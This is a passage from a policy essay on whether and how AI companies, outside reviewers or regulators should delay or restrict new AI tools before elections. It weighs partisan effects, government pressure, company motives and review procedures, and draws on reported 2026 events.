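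Someone also has to decide when the check ends. In an ordinary week with no substitutes, the check prevents 0.8 units of harm and loses 0.2 units of benefit, so the company should keep it. If substitutes allow 75 percent of the misuse to happen anyway, the check prevents only 0.2 units of harm, which equals the benefit lost. The company could remove the check two weeks after the vote, or two weeks after the second round if the country holds one. If the company promised only to remove it "after the election", users in a country with two rounds wouldn't know which round it meant.

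### Who gains from the delay?

Even a well-reasoned delay can favor one side in the election. Republican sponsors paid for most of the AI-made ads that researchers found in the 2026 midterms, so holding back a much better video generator that autumn would probably have hurt Republican campaigns more than Democratic ones, whatever the company intended. A delay can also favor rich campaigns, which can afford to hire film crews or translators instead.

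A company can adopt its rule well before anyone knows who will benefit, even though it can't make the effects equal. It could commit a year ahead to using the same sensitive period and tests for every national election, and publish both. Changing the rule six weeks before a vote would invite suspicion even if the change were sensible.

Restricting access also creates a problem if the developer doesn't disclose who has it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose which organizations could use GPT-5.6 during its preview, or even what kinds they were. That secrecy may have been reasonable for a cybersecurity preview, but if a company restricted a persuasive voice tool during a campaign, outsiders would need to know that no political consultants had access.

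A government that wants to win the election may itself ask for a delay. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6, argues that such a pause gives an authoritarian government a chance to shape how a model describes the world. The post has no evidence that this happened. But after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Unless OpenAI lists the changes, outsiders can't tell whether they all concerned security.

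Anthropic's dispute with the government raised the same doubt. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that the company was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court when officials forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An article in War on the Rocks says that some people would call the order retaliation, but that even a sound technical case requires a structured process. The argument for a structured process is stronger, because outsiders cannot establish the officials' motives. A company that receives such a request before an election should publish it and what it changed in response, unless the law or a real security risk prevents that.

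Companies can also gain from a delay. The blog post calls a government-requested pause great marketing because customers may want a product that officials consider too dangerous to release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, describes how both companies called for regulation and independent testing shortly before the midterms and their expected stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic answered that it had asked for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

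Companies may also influence the rules that apply to them. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited AI companies' leaders to a signing ceremony in May 2026 for an order on voluntary safety reviews. A few last-minute calls stopped the order. The revised version that President Trump signed in June gave the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, according to Tech Policy Press. The shorter period suits developers, but that alone does not prove they asked for it.

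A company's stated reason for a delay may be true even if the delay also brings it publicity or profit. Mozilla's fixes were useful whatever Project Glasswing did for Anthropic's reputation. But a company's motive is hard to observe, so outsiders should judge the evidence for the delay and who is worse off because of it. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures so that laboratories can't use the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

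### Who should decide?

The developer knows its tool best and can act within hours. It can also withdraw a hosted product without anyone's permission, which matters when misuse spreads as quickly as it did on Grok. But it profits from an early release, may profit from a well-publicized delay, and has no mandate from the voters whose election could be affected. OpenAI may have been right that Astra's safeguards were good enough, but outsiders had to take much of that judgment on trust.

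Outside reviewers have less to gain than the developer does. OpenAI itself argued in September 2026 that AI companies need independent auditors if the government won't regulate them. Biology offers some rules for choosing them. The July 2026 policy requires a university's review committee to have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research they examine. For an election tool, the reviewers should include people who have run elections in the country concerned, since a security engineer may not know which false message would cause the most trouble at a polling station.

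Outside review can also be slow, and one very cautious reviewer can hold everything up. Ovadya and Whittlestone say that review boards for research on people avoid some of this by exempting the lowest-risk studies, giving others a quick review, and fully reviewing only the rest. A panel for AI tools could clear a small update in a day and save its time for a new ability such as automated phone persuasion. It could also check who receives early access. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote that researchers often used "error-prone ad-hoc Googling" to vet people who asked for their models. A panel would still depend on the developer for information and probably for money, so it should be able to publish its disagreements.

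Only a regulator can make every rival wait, which would stop the most optimistic developer from releasing while others hold back and would remove most of the legal risk of a joint delay. A regulator also answers to the public, at least indirectly. According to Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei has argued that governments should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

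The US government has not yet offered much of that protection. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy prevents companies from preparing for the tests and voters from checking whether officials treat every company alike. The government is also slow. It took 441 days to write a policy it had promised in 120, so it is poorly placed to decide on a tool that is due ten weeks before a vote.

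The regulator could instead write general rules between elections and leave individual launches to others. An election authority independent of the government would do this better than a ministry whose leaders are running for office. The developer could decide on its own to apply a consent check, or to delay a hosted tool until a date it has published. Outside reviewers should have to agree to any extension past that date, because that is where the biology pauses went wrong. They should also review any open-weight release beforehand, since the company cannot undo it.
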